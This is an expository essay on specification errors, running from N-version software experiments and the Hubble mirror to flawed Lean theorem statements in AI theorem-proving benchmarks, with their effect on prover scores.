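| No limit | 0 | 500 |

Five versions are nearly twelve times as reliable as one by the experimenter's measure, but about two and a half times as reliable for the users. Adding more versions will help the users little.

Some programmers notice an absurd requirement and do something sensible instead, so q may be less than 1. Voting can then do harm. Suppose 60% of programmers follow the wrong sentence and 40% quietly correct it. A single program chosen at random has a 40% chance of handling the affected inputs correctly, but a majority vote among many programs almost never does, because the programmers who corrected the sentence are outvoted. Eckhardt and Lee use the same figure, q = 0.6 on some inputs, to show that adding versions can make a system worse than a single program.

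Managers can try to give the teams different weaknesses, for example by requiring different algorithms. Salako and Strigini describe Littlewood and Miller's extension of the model, in which versions A and B come from different processes and have their own functions q_A and q_B. The chance that both fail becomes E[q_A]E[q_B] + Cov(q_A, q_B). The covariance is negative if inputs that are hard for one team tend to be easy for the other, and the versions then fail together less often than independent versions would. But where the specification is wrong, both functions equal 1 whatever algorithms the teams use, so the pair still fails on at least the share b.

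Salako and Strigini also question whether isolating the teams is always best. If one team asks about a doubtful requirement and the manager sends a correction to every team, the correction removes a likely cause of failure from all the versions. It may also spread one team's view of the problem to the others. For an error in the specification, this is usually worth the risk, because the teams would otherwise have shared the error.

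### Simulated specification errors

In an example from *Reducing Uncertainty About Common-Mode Failures*, by Voas, Ghosh and colleagues, a specification states the wrong temperature for starting a reactor's emergency cooling, so three separately written controllers all start it at the wrong temperature. But many requirements concern intermediate calculations, and an error in one of those may or may not reach the output.

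Voas and Kassab, in *Simulating Specification Errors and Ambiguities in Systems Employing Design Diversity*, used *fault injection*, the deliberate corruption of a running program, to find out how often this happens. Suppose the specification says that altitude is the sum of two quantities when it should be their difference. Every version will compute the wrong altitude somewhere in its code. Voas and Kassab imitated this by changing the relevant value in one version and changing the corresponding value in each of the other versions by the same amount. They then checked whether this changed the result of the vote.

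Voas and Kassab tried this on five student programs for the traffic lights at a junction, with 11 requirements and 510 inputs, which made 5,610 test cases. They had to discard 31% of these because the programs did not reach a majority even before any corruption. In 23% of the rest, the simulated error changed the result of the vote. The requirement for the eastbound red light was the most sensitive, with 164 changed results. They suggest that engineers use such counts to decide which requirements to examine most closely.

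The other 77% cannot simply be attributed to voting, because an altered value often has no effect on the output of a single program either, and Voas and Kassab give no figures for single programs. They also measured changes in the vote against the student programs' earlier output, which may not have been right. A larger gap, which they point out, is that their method cannot easily simulate an incomplete specification. When a requirement is missing, as in the sorting specification that the empty-list program satisfies, there is no value to corrupt.

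Voas, Ghosh and colleagues used a related method to simulate unrelated programming mistakes in three versions of the traffic controller. Versions A and B had the most similar code, and C was quite different. Yet A and C produced 631 potential common failures, against 156 for A and B, largely because A and C set their initial values similarly. The similarity of two programs' code is evidently a poor guide to whether they will fail together.

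### Writing more than one specification

If the problem is that everyone works from the same specification, the obvious remedy is to have more than one. C. V. Ramamoorthy and his colleagues had two specifications written independently in a formal language, and checked that they were consistent before anyone programmed from them. Kelly and Avizienis used three specifications of one problem, one in English, one in a program design notation and one in the formal language OBJ. Programmers wrote 18 versions from these.

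However, one person wrote all three of Kelly and Avizienis's specifications, so a requirement that person misunderstood could have gone into all three, despite their different notations. The results were also not encouraging. Knight and Leveson report that the average failure rate was 0.27 for single versions and 0.20 for groups of three. They add that the 100 test inputs may have been chosen for difficulty, which makes these rates hard to compare with those from Knight and Leveson's own experiment.

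Bishop is doubtful about using several specifications routinely. In the experiments he reviewed, formal notations reduced omissions and ambiguities, but the benefit of having several specifications was uncertain, and they might not be equivalent. He concludes that engineers would in practice use a single good specification method unless they could prove the alternatives equivalent. Differences between specifications are a serious concern for programs that must vote in flight, because versions that correctly implement different specifications will disagree. During development, the same disagreement is useful because someone can investigate it.

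Some systems introduce diversity before the specification, by giving the versions different jobs. Voas, Ghosh and colleagues report that the two types of flight-control computer in the Airbus A320 come from different manufacturers and have different functional specifications. Bishop recommends diversity at this level because several programs for one requirement may give only "high conformity to the wrong specification". For example, a reactor could have one shutdown system that responds to temperature and another that responds to pressure. A wrong temperature limit would then affect only one of them, but both would still depend on the same engineers' understanding of which accidents are possible.

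### Comparing formalizations by proof

Proof assistants let people compare specifications without writing programs from them. Several people, or several runs of a language model, each translate the same text into a formal statement, and a prover tries to show that the statements are equivalent.

A program's specification is a relation between an input x and an output y. Two specifications R₁ and R₂ are equivalent if, for every x and y, R₁(x, y) holds exactly when R₂(x, y) does. Suppose one translator of the sorting task requires the output to be in ascending order and to be a rearrangement of the input. Another requires ascending order and says that each number must occur equally often in the input and the output. A prover can show that these differently worded specifications are equivalent. If a third translator forgets the requirement about elements, one example is enough to reveal the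 difference. The input 2, 1 with the empty list as output satisfies the third specification but not the other two. The comparison therefore exposes the empty-list loophole before any person or model exploits it.

Sometimes the prover finds neither a proof nor an example. The specifications may differ, or the proof may only be hard, and a person has to check which.

Checking whether two theorem statements are equivalent takes more care, because in ordinary logic any two true statements are equivalent. For example, 2 + 2 = 4 is equivalent to Fermat's Last Theorem, since anyone who can prove both can show that each implies the other without using either as an assumption. The check is therefore informative only if the prover is limited to simple steps, such as unfolding definitions and rearranging conditions, or if the check compares the hypotheses and conclusions separately.

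Such a comparison can work even for an open problem like the Collatz conjecture. Let A be the Collatz statement that mistakenly includes zero, and B the version restricted to positive numbers. A implies B, since B covers fewer numbers. But A is false at zero, so a proof that B implies A would disprove the Collatz conjecture. The prover will almost certainly fail to prove this implication, and someone who asks why will discover the problem with zero.

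The Eckhardt and Lee model also applies to translators. Let r(c) be the chance that a randomly chosen translator gets clause c of the text wrong. Averaged over clauses, two independent translators both get a clause wrong with probability E[r]² + Var(r). Suppose a text has 98 easy clauses, with r = 0.01, and two hard ones, with r = 0.5. On average, a single translator makes about one error in the easy clauses and one in the hard ones. If the first translator gets an easy clause wrong, the second has a 1% chance of getting it wrong too, but for a hard clause the chance is 50%. When both get the same clause wrong, comparing their translations can expose the problem only if their errors differ.

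Comparing translators' specifications works well for forgotten conditions, reversed inequalities and other random slips. It works less well for a phrase that most readers misunderstand in the same way. A request to "remove duplicates" from 5, 3, 5, 2 might mean keeping one 5 or dropping both. If translators choose differently, the disagreement shows that someone has to ask the customer. If they all keep one 5 and the customer wanted neither, their specifications will be equivalent and wrong. Runs of one language model are especially likely to agree in this way, since they share their training.

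If the text itself is wrong, r = 1 for that clause. For example, if the text asks only for output in ascending order, ten faithful translations will all be provably equivalent, and a program that always returns the empty list will satisfy every one of them.

### The Hubble mirror

The Hubble Space Telescope went into orbit in April 1990 with a main mirror of the wrong shape. The original design was right, but the device that the opticians used as their working specification was faulty.

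A telescope mirror like Hubble's is hard to test because its surface is not part of a sphere. Opticians use a *null corrector*, a set of lenses or mirrors that makes a correctly shaped mirror look spherical in the test. They measure, polish where the mirror deviates and measure again. NASA's *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990) explains that the manufacturer, Perkin-Elmer, built a new type of null corrector from two small mirrors and a lens. The spacing between these parts had to be accurate to 10 micrometres, but the lens was out of place by 1.3 millimetres, 130 times that tolerance.

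Perkin-Elmer's opticians then polished the mirror until it matched the null corrector more closely than the contract required. Because the null corrector was faulty, this precise work gave the mirror the wrong shape. The company relied on this one instrument both to shape and to verify the mirror, and NASA accepted the plan. Repeating the test with the same instrument would have confirmed the wrong result.

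Unlike the experiments with one specification, this project had other instruments based on the correct shape. To align the apparatus, Perkin-Elmer had built an *inverse null corrector*, which imitated the reflection from a perfect mirror. When its staff placed it under the main instrument, the test pattern showed an error where there should have been none. They also saw the error when they measured the curvature at the centre of the finished mirror with an older type of null corrector, made only of lenses.

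The company discounted both results. It considered the lens-based instrument less precise than the new one and assumed, without an independent check, that the lens-based one had caused the discrepancy. Lew Allen, who chaired the investigation, said that senior staff had dismissed the data as the product of faulty test equipment, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990). A less precise instrument can still detect a gross error, even though it is natural to suspect that instrument first when two disagree. Here, two less precise instruments showed the same fault in the best one. The investigators later found that the lens-based instrument was accurate to about a twentieth of the error in the mirror.

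NASA's report also describes a project under great pressure. Costs had risen several-fold, the schedule had slipped and the programme was threatened with cancellation. The conflicting data worried some members of the division that made the mirror, but the company's design scientists and NASA's managers testified that they had not known about it. A full test of the assembled telescope would have cost about as much as its optical assembly, and nobody arranged a cheaper test to look for large errors.

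In July 1990 the investigators put the inverse null corrector back under the main instrument, which Perkin-Elmer had left in place, and photographed the test pattern. It was almost identical to one dated June 1982 that they found in an employee's notebook.

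## How do theorem statements in Lean come to say the wrong thing, and how often?

A theorem statement in Lean both guides the work on a proof and provides the check on the result, as the null corrector did for Hubble's mirror. Errors in the statement are often tiny, such as a variable with the wrong type. Lean gives no warning, because the faulty statement is still well-formed.

A wrong statement may be too weak. It may be false and so have no valid proof, which is the extreme form of being too strict. Or it may be a different theorem, sometimes a more general one. The fragments below omit the proof, which in a benchmark is usually `sorry`, and some are slightly shortened.

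### Arithmetic with unfamiliar rules

FormalMath, a benchmark of 5,560 problems, includes a question about a quantity P = t² − 12t + 180 that changes over six days. It asks on which day P equals 160, and the answer is day 2. Ammanamanchi and colleagues reproduce the Lean version:

```lean
theorem u_math_684 (t : ℕ) (ht : 1 ≤ t ∧ t ≤ 6) :
    t^2 - 12*t + 180 = 160 ↔ t = 2
```

The first line declares a natural number `t` and a hypothesis, `ht`, that it lies between 1 and 6. The second line states that the formula equals 160 exactly when `t` is 2. But natural numbers cannot be negative, so Lean's subtraction on them stops at zero, and 4 − 24 is 0. On day 2 the formula gives 180, as it does on the other five days, so the statement is false and cannot be proved.

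Truncated subtraction can even reverse a relation. Another FormalMath problem compares the set M of numbers a² + 1 with the set N of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. Since b² − 4b + 5 equals (b − 2)² + 1, N contains all of M and also the number 1. In Lean's natural numbers, however, the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 for b all give 5, so N contains only 5, 10, 17 and so on. M contains all of these and also 2, so N is a proper subset of M, and the Lean statement has the relation backwards.

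The same rule can also make a statement too weak. A claim that a difference is at least zero may be hard to prove for real numbers but holds automatically for natural numbers.

Division causes similar trouble. A function in Lean has to return a value for every input, so Mathlib defines any number divided by zero as zero. This creates no contradiction, because the library's theorems about division include the condition that the divisor is not zero wherever they need it. The author of a new statement has to remember the condition too. One textbook exercise asks for a proof that (∑ aⱼbⱼ)² ≤ (∑ j·aⱼ²)(∑ bⱼ²/j), where j runs from 1 to n:

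```lean
theorem exercise_6_3 {n : ℕ} (a b : Fin n → ℝ) :
    (∑ i : Fin n, a i * b i)^2 ≤
      (∑ i : Fin n, (i : ℝ) * a i^2) *
      (∑ i : Fin n, b i^2 / (i : ℝ))
```

`a` and `b` are lists of n real numbers, and `Fin n` is the type of positions in such a list, which Lean numbers from 0 to n − 1. Each sum therefore starts at 0 instead of 1. The first term of the second sum has weight 0, and the first term of the third is b₀²/0, which is also 0 in Lean. For n = 1 the theorem reduces to (a₀b₀)² ≤ 0, which is false when a₀ and b₀ are both 1. Replacing `i` with `i + 1` in the weights fixes the theorem.

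A theorem statement can be wrong because Lean reads a fraction as natural-number division. The smallest whole number n with 1/2 < n/9 is 5, which is written in Lean as `IsLeast {n | 1/2 < n/9} 5`. Unless a type annotation specifies rational or real numbers, Lean treats these as natural numbers and discards remainders when it divides. Then 1/2 is 0, the smallest n with n/9 above 0 is 9, and the statement is false.

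Some library functions differ from their school versions in subtler ways. In school, the cube root of −8 is −2, but Mathlib's general power function, which has to work for every real exponent, makes (−8)^(1/3) equal to 1. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) reports that this definition makes a statement false in miniF2F, a widely used benchmark of 488 problems, many of them from competitions. The statement is that if the cube root of r plus its reciprocal is 3, then r³ + 1/r³ = 5778. For r ≈ −143.6, Lean's value for the cube root is about 2.618 and its reciprocal is about 0.382, so the hypothesis holds, but r³ + 1/r³ is negative.

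### When zero counts

The natural numbers start at 0 in Lean but at 1 in many textbooks. In another FormalMath problem, the terms a_d of a sequence, taken over all divisors d of n, add up to 2ⁿ for every positive n. The task is to prove that n divides aₙ.

```lean
theorem algebra_56552 (a : ℕ → ℕ)
    (ha : ∀ n, ∑ d ∈ n.divisors, a d = 2^n) :
    ∀ n, n ∣ a n
```

The hypothesis `ha` covers every natural number, including 0. Mathlib gives 0 an empty list of divisors, so for n = 0 the hypothesis equates an empty sum, which is 0, with 2⁰, which is 1. No sequence satisfies this, so the theorem is a *vacuous statement*, one that holds trivially because its hypotheses can never all be true. It is too weak because the same hypothesis would prove anything.

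Repairing `ha` by restricting it to positive n, but leaving the last line unchanged, makes the theorem false instead of trivial. For n = 0, the last line requires 0 to divide a₀, which is true only if a₀ is 0, and the repaired hypothesis doesn't constrain a₀.

Definitions can contain the same slip and pass it on to every theorem that uses them. *Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from its collection of 7,559 Lean statements, mostly about research mathematics. A group has polynomial growth if, for some constants C and d, the number of elements within n steps of the identity is at most C·n^d. The Lean definition required this for every n, including 0. At n = 0 the number of elements is 1, because the identity itself counts, but C·0^d is 0 unless d = 0. With d = 0 the bound is a constant, so only finite groups could qualify, which excluded the integers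 under addition, a standard example of polynomial growth.

### Missing conditions

Whether a missing condition makes a theorem weaker or stronger depends on where it was. Ammanamanchi and colleagues group missing hypotheses with other omissions that leave a statement weaker and easier than the original. That is right for an omitted conclusion, but dropping a hypothesis makes a theorem claim more, since it must now hold in cases that the hypothesis excluded. One of their main examples comes from a linear algebra textbook by Sheldon Axler. In current Lean syntax it reads:

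```lean
theorem exercise_3_8 {F V W : Type*} [Field F]
    [AddCommGroup V] [Module F V]
    [AddCommGroup W] [Module F W] (T : V →ₗ[F] W) :
    ∃ U : Submodule F V, U ⊓ LinearMap.ker T = ⊥ ∧
      LinearMap.range T = LinearMap.range (T.domRestrict U)
```

The first three lines introduce two vector spaces, V and W, over a field F, and a linear map T from V to W. The fourth states that V has a subspace U that shares only the zero vector with the kernel of T, the set of vectors that T sends to zero. The last states that T produces the same outputs from U as from all of V. The Lean version omits the assumption in Axler's exercise that V has finite dimension.

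The result does not depend on the missing hypothesis, although Ammanamanchi and colleagues say it does. If U is chosen so that every vector in V is the sum of one vector from U and one from the kernel, then U yields every output, because T sends the kernel part to zero. In infinite dimensions such a U exists by the axiom of choice, which is one of Lean's three standard axioms. The Lean theorem is therefore true and more general than the exercise, so a proof of it also proves the exercise.

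One competition problem in CombiBench, a benchmark of 100 combinatorics problems, had two errors in its first Lean version. The problem is to prove that if the midpoint of every pair of 997 points in a plane is coloured red, there are at least 1,991 red points. The Lean version did not require the points to be distinct. If all 997 coincide, there is only one red point, so the statement was false. It also allowed a point to pair with itself, which coloured all the original points red. The corrected version fixes both errors. Fixing only the first would have made the theorem true but too weak, because the extra red points make 1,991 easier to reach.

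A condition on something that the theorem says exists works the other way round. Another exercise asks for a proof that every group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some prime p that divides 312. Such a subgroup's size is the largest power of p that divides 312. The Lean version ends with:

```lean
∃ (p : ℕ) (P : Sylow p G), P.Normal
```

This statement is far too weak because it says that a number p and a normal Sylow p-subgroup P exist without requiring p to be prime or to divide 312. A solver can choose p = 5. The largest power of 5 that divides 312 is 1, so the subgroup contains only the identity, and that subgroup is normal in every group.

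### Half of the question

Problem 6 of the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for a proof of an inequality about the sides of a triangle, and then asks when equality occurs. The original miniF2F version contains only the inequality:

```lean
theorem imo_1983_p6 (a b c : ℝ)
    (h₀ : 0 < a ∧ 0 < b ∧ 0 < c)
    (h₁ : c < a + b) (h₂ : b < a + c) (h₃ : a < b + c) :
    0 ≤ a^2*b*(a - b) + …
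```

The hypothesis `h₀` makes the three sides positive, and the other hypotheses ensure that they form a triangle. The last line begins the inequality, and the two omitted terms follow the same pattern with the letters rotated. The statement is too weak because proving the inequality, though real mathematics, answers only half of the question. A later version by the company Harmonic adds that equality holds exactly when all three sides are equal.

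Ospanov and colleagues wanted solvers to find that condition themselves, so in their competition version they left a blank definition for it. But a solver can fill the blank with the equation itself. The second half of the theorem then becomes the trivial claim that equality occurs exactly when equality occurs, and the kernel will accept it. Firsching and colleagues, who use similar blanks, acknowledge that Lean can check whether an answer leads to a valid proof but not whether the answer is meaningful.

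Lean statements of maximum problems also often leave out the requirement that the maximum be reached. One miniF2F problem asks for the largest value of an expression, which is 112. The original Lean statement requires a proof that the expression never exceeds 112, but not that it ever equals 112. The statement would still be true if 112 were replaced with 200.

### For every, or for some

ProverBench, a set of 325 problems from the AI company DeepSeek, contains a statement with several errors. In English, the statement is that the whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy satisfy x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x.

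```lean
theorem general_solution_quadratic_equation
    (x y u : ℤ) (n : ℕ) :
    x^2 + y^2 - 1 = 4*x*y →
      x + u * Real.sqrt 3 = (2 + Real.sqrt 3)^n
```

Lean treats the variables before the colon as "for every". In the English problem, each solution corresponds to some n, but in the Lean theorem, each solution must satisfy the equation for every n and every u, because nothing connects u to y − 2x. For instance, x = 0 and y = 1 is a solution, and setting u = 0 and n = 0 in the theorem gives 0 = 1.

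The English source is also wrong, so correcting the quantifier would not be enough. Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out that x and u are swapped and that the left side should be u + x√3. The corrected formula holds for x = 0 and y = 1, where u = 1 and the left side is 1, or (2 + √3)⁰. But it fails for another solution, x = 1 and y = 0, where u = −2 and the left side is −2 + √3. This is negative, so it is not a power of 2 + √3. A faithful statement also has to account for signs.

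The order of quantifiers matters as well. A graph problem in *Formal Conjectures* asks whether, for every k from 4 upwards, there is a graph that needs k colours and has certain further properties. The first version fixed the set V of vertices before it mentioned k:

```lean
∀ k ≥ 4, ∀ r ≥ 1, ∃ G : SimpleGraph V, G.IsErdos944 k r
```

In the original version, the question is whether one set of vertices works for every k, which is different from the intended question and much easier. With three vertices the answer is no, since a graph that needs four colours has at least four vertices. The repair moves the choice of V to after `∃`.

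### Hypotheses that contradict each other

An older CombiBench statement concerns an infinite word W in two letters that repeats itself. The problem calls its shortest repeating length N and assumes that N is greater than 2ⁿ, where n is a positive whole number. The relevant hypotheses were:

```lean
(hN  : 2^n < N)
(hW  : Function.Periodic W N)
(hW' : ∀ N' < N, ¬ Function.Periodic W N')
```

The second line is the hypothesis that W is unchanged by a shift of N letters. The third is meant to rule out any shorter shift with this effect. But 0 is less than N, and a shift of 0 letters leaves every word unchanged, so the third hypothesis is false for every word. Ammanamanchi and colleagues show a model-generated proof that derives a contradiction from these hypotheses in a few lines and then concludes the theorem, without any argument about words. The fix is to require 0 < N′.

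Translating two reasonable phrases separately can also produce a contradiction. One inequality is about numbers a₁ < a₂ < … < aₙ, with aₙ₊₁ defined as a₁ to simplify a cyclic formula. The Lean version puts all n + 1 numbers in one list and requires both that the list increase and that its last entry equal its first.

### Where the errors come from

Firsching and colleagues sort misformalizations by their origin. At the *translation* level, the informal statement is accurate and explicit, but the person or model writing the Lean version gets it wrong. At the *underspecified* level, the source is accurate but omits something. At the *source* level, the informal text differs from what its author meant. They divide these levels into six types and count 291 repairs.

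| Level | Type | What went wrong | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Syntactic | Lean parsed the text in an unexpected way | 9 (3%) |
| Translation | Semantic | The writer overlooked how Lean represents a type or operation | 103 (35%) |
| Translation | Misrepresentation | The writer mistranslated the text, for instance with a wrong quantifier or an omitted hypothesis | 140 (48%) |
| Underspecified | Implicit convention | The source relied on a condition that experts take for granted | 23 (8%) |
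| Source | Reporting | The statement changed as people repeated it | 15 (5%) |
| Source | Mathematical | The original text contained a mathematical mistake | 1 (0.3%) |

A misplaced bracket is enough to cause a syntactic error. One problem is to determine whether a certain sequence of ratios has an infinite upper limit. In the Lean version, the closing bracket came after "= ∞" instead of before it, so Lean took the upper limit of a sequence of true-or-false claims, one for each ratio, that the ratio is infinite. Every ratio is finite, so the answer to the misstated question is no.

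One Lean statement was wrong because it left out an implicit convention. The original problem, by the mathematician Ben Green, takes two sets of whole numbers between 1 and N, each with at least N^0.49 members, and asks whether some member of the first plus some member of the second must be composite. Green meant this for sufficiently large N, but the Lean version included every N from 1. The claim fails at N = 1, because both sets contain only 1 and the only sum is 2, which is prime.

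The types describe how an error arose but not its effect. For example, stopping at zero made the six-day problem false, while another semantic slip, about the number 0, made the divisor problem vacuous. The percentages cover only the errors that people have found and fixed. Firsching and colleagues regularly run automated provers on the collection, which exposes statements that are surprisingly easy to prove or disprove. A statement that is slightly wrong but as hard as the original is more likely to go unnoticed. Errors in the source may also be under-represented, because finding them usually requires knowing the subject.

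*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) reports different figures for the same repository, with 511 merged fixes and 3,604 statements as of October 2, 2026. The two teams evidently count both fixes and statements differently. Neither ratio of fixes to statements is an error rate, because one statement may need several fixes and others may contain errors that nobody has noticed.

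### How many statements are wrong

Published figures range from a few per cent to about 40%, mainly because auditors look for different things.

In the largest audit, Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers on 10,318 statements from 13 versions of five benchmarks and obtained 4,833 findings. Most are warnings that a statement divides or subtracts without an obvious guarantee that Lean's result will match the one in ordinary mathematics. In a hand-labelled set of 55 warnings, 42 correctly identified a missing condition and 13 were false alarms. Even a missing condition may be harmless if Lean's different result doesn't affect the conclusion.

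They report that 398 of the findings come with a machine-checkable certificate, such as a counterexample or a proof that the hypotheses contradict each other. But half of these findings, 199, are that ProverBench files contain axioms. A solver may be able to cite an axiom instead of proving anything, but the axiom's presence does not make a statement false or vacuous. One of their printed examples is the axiom that −a/(1 + a) > −1 whenever a > −1, which is true.

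These totals are not error rates, because a single statement can produce several findings and seven of the 13 versions are variants of miniF2F, so the checkers may have found the same mistake several times. The full FormalMath set, counted once, has 141 certified findings among its 5,560 problems, so at most 2.5% of its statements have a certified error. The true share of wrong statements could be much higher, because checkers that see only the Lean text cannot detect when it omits part of the English question.

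People who compare the Lean text with the source find more errors. Firsching and colleagues audited a random sample of 100 statements from *Formal Conjectures*, using earlier repairs, manual checks and language models. They found 14 unfaithful statements, which they describe as a lower bound. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were still valid problems at least as hard as the originals. Four were unprovable, and three were weaker than intended.

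With a sample of this size, 14% is consistent with a true rate of about 9% to 22%. The sample also excluded open conjectures, and 43 of its statements were supporting material, mostly simple tests of definitions. Nearly all of these already have proofs in the collection. If all 14 errors were among the other 57 statements, about a quarter of those would be wrong.

Theorem statements written and reviewed by experts can still be wrong. Browning and colleagues spent ten months formalising the main results of 50 papers from the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal in pure mathematics. People with expertise in several fields and experience with Lean wrote the statements and reviewed each one in depth. Two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, then audited the statements and found mistakes in the formalisation of 11 papers, or 22%, which the team fixed before release. Browning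 and colleagues do not say how serious the mistakes were. They began with the easiest statements, and 36 of the 50 papers were in the lowest of their five levels of difficulty.

In another seven papers, the published theorem itself lacked an assumption it needed to be true. For example, one theorem in combinatorics gives an upper bound that includes the logarithm of a certain size. If that size is 1, the logarithm is 0 and so is the bound, but the quantity being bounded is positive. Browning and colleagues call nearly all of these slips trivial, and a mathematician would read past them, but a Lean statement that copied the published wording would be false.

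The highest figure is for miniF2F, where Ospanov and colleagues judged that about 40% of the 488 original Lean statements contained an error. Their November 2025 revision changed more than 300 of the 488. Sixteen of the originals were unprovable, 88 were simpler than the English problem, and 81 were "excessively simplified", meaning that the goal had changed substantially. Most of these errors made problems easier, whereas in *Formal Conjectures* unprovable statements slightly outnumbered weakened ones.

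Some of these judgements are debatable. In a 1990 competition problem, the solver must find the positive x that makes the sum of three fractions zero. The original Lean version included hypotheses that the denominators were not zero. Ospanov and colleagues removed them because they are not in the English problem, and counted the original as simplified. But anyone who writes a fraction already assumes that its denominator is not zero. The new theorem is true but hardly more faithful to the English problem, and it is harder to prove because the solver has to rule out cases that exist only because Lean assigns a value to division by zero.

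The revision also contains errors. In one multiple-choice question, the English options include 0, 1, 2 and log₂ 5, but the options in the revised Lean statement, as Ospanov and colleagues print it, are 2, 4, 6, 30 and 32. A solver can still prove the statement because the right answer, 2, is in both lists. Ospanov and colleagues also say they wrote Lean proofs for every problem, but Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that their checkers found three counterexamples in each of the two revised versions. A proved theorem cannot have a counterexample, so either one of these reports is wrong or the two teams examined different files.

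Errors can remain in a popular benchmark for years. Yousefzadeh and Cao (2025) report in *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* that another team was still reporting unprovable statements in miniF2F, released in 2021, in April 2025. They blame the custom of publishing theorem statements without proofs, and want benchmark creators to prove every statement before release. That would catch false statements, but it would be less useful against statements that are too weak, since those are easier to prove than the originals.

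### When models write the statements

Many newer statements come from *autoformalizers*, language models that translate English problems into Lean. Developers often have another language model judge the translations. Ospanov and colleagues had the autoformalizer Herald make up to 128 attempts at each problem in the miniF2F test set. An automated judge accepted its translations for 97.5% of the problems, but Lean experts who examined the first attempt that compiled accepted only 62.7%. For a second autoformalizer, Kimina, the figures were 98.4% and 90.6%. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the judge could choose among many attempts and the experts examined only one. But Ospanov and colleagues also observed that the judge dismissed small discrepancies that changed the meaning.

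*StepFun-Formalizer* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a mistranslated word problem. A customer needs at least 550 donuts, which come in dozens at $7.49 a dozen, so the cheapest order is 46 dozen for $344.54. Kimina's translation requires the number of donuts to be a multiple of 12 but multiplies that number by $7.49, the price of a dozen. The cheapest order then costs $4,134.48, so the claim that the answer is $344.54 is false.

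Wu and colleagues score translators more strictly, by having Lean prove that each translation is equivalent to a reference statement. Their best model matched the reference on 40.5% of a FormalMath subset and 26.7% of ProverBench. Some of the remaining translations are correct, because the method allows only one simple search command for the proof and so misses some equivalent statements. The reference may also be faulty. For example, a correct translation of the English version of the six-day problem would not match the false statement in FormalMath.

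### What the errors do to scores

An unprovable statement lowers every prover's score, and one that is weaker than intended can raise it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 statements with certified errors from four datasets and ran two provers on them before and after repair. All the originals were unprovable, so both provers scored zero. On the repaired versions, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. In ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics, many errors had made statements weaker. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that repairs to ProofNet lowered the pass rates of the provers they tested, but they give no figures.

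Both effects appear in the miniF2F revision. The table shows how many test problems DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved in the original version and in the simpler of the two revised versions, with up to 32 attempts per problem. The last two rows are calculated from rounded percentages, so they may be off by one.

| Fault in the original statement | Problems | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|
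| Unprovable | 13 | 0 | 5 |
| Simplified | 40 | 36 | 29 |
| Excessively simplified | 45 | 37 | 27 |
| None of these | 146 | 106 | 105 |
| Total | 244 | 179 | 166 |

The total fell by 13, or about five percentage points, which understates how much the errors had distorted the result. The prover lost 17 problems that had been too easy and gained five that had been impossible. In a benchmark with more unprovable statements, the losses and gains could cancel out.

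Weak statements can also hide differences between provers. Goedel-Prover-SFT and Kimina-Prover-Distill-7B each solved 33 of the 45 excessively simplified problems in their original form. After the repairs, Kimina solved 24 and Goedel 13.

The distortion was larger when Ospanov and colleagues tested a complete system, in which Kimina's autoformalizer translated the English problems and a newer prover, Goedel-V2, proved the results. On the original test set, the pair scored 77.5% when every accepted proof counted. The score fell to 49.2% when experts gave no credit for oversimplified versions of the problems, which means more than a third of the accepted proofs were correct proofs of the wrong theorem.

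Firsching and colleagues write that current systems routinely solve more than 99% of miniF2F. The original test set has 244 statements, 13 of them unprovable, so a sound prover could solve at most 94.7% of it. Scores above 99% must therefore come from a corrected version. Several corrected versions are in circulation, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that researchers often do not report which one they used.

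## When is a specification wrong if the intention was never clear?

People who repair miniF2F can compare each Lean statement with the competition problem it formalizes. Research problems may have no such reference. For example, the person who posed a problem may have written it in two different forms and died before anyone noticed the difference.

### Two versions of Erdős problem 124

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects Paul Erdős's problems. One night in November 2025, Boris Alexeev picked several that the site listed as open and gave them to Aristotle, an AI system from Harmonic that writes Lean proofs. Alexeev recounts in *Formalization of Erdős problems* that he woke to an email saying Aristotle had solved problem 124.

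The problem starts with a few whole numbers, called bases, such as 3, 4 and 7. The sum of 1/(d − 1) over all the bases d must be at least 1, and for 3, 4 and 7 it is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. Each base has a list of its powers, starting from 1, so the list for 3 is 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of entries from these lists, with each entry used at most once.

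The answer is yes, and the proof is short. Merging the lists in order of size gives 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16 and so on. For any entry x, the powers of d smaller than x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Over all the bases, the entries smaller than x therefore add up to at least x − 1, so no entry exceeds the sum of the earlier ones by more than 1. By Brown's criterion, a known result, the sums of such a list include every positive whole number. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao, who pointed out that the problem follows from this criterion.

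Erdős and three co-authors had posed a harder version in 1996. It excludes the first few powers of each base, however many, and assumes that the bases have no common factor. Without the 1s, the sums cannot reach 1 or 2, and the short argument fails. The question is then whether the sums miss only finitely many numbers. Erdős restated the problem in two collections published in 1997, shortly after his death, where the powers start from 1.

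In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), a thread on Lean's forum, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London soon wrote that there seemed to be an issue with the formal statement, though he had not read it carefully. The statement did initially have an unintended extra hypothesis, according to its source, *Formal Conjectures*. Aristotle's proof never used that hypothesis, so it also proves the statement without it, and the mistake does not explain why the problem was easy.

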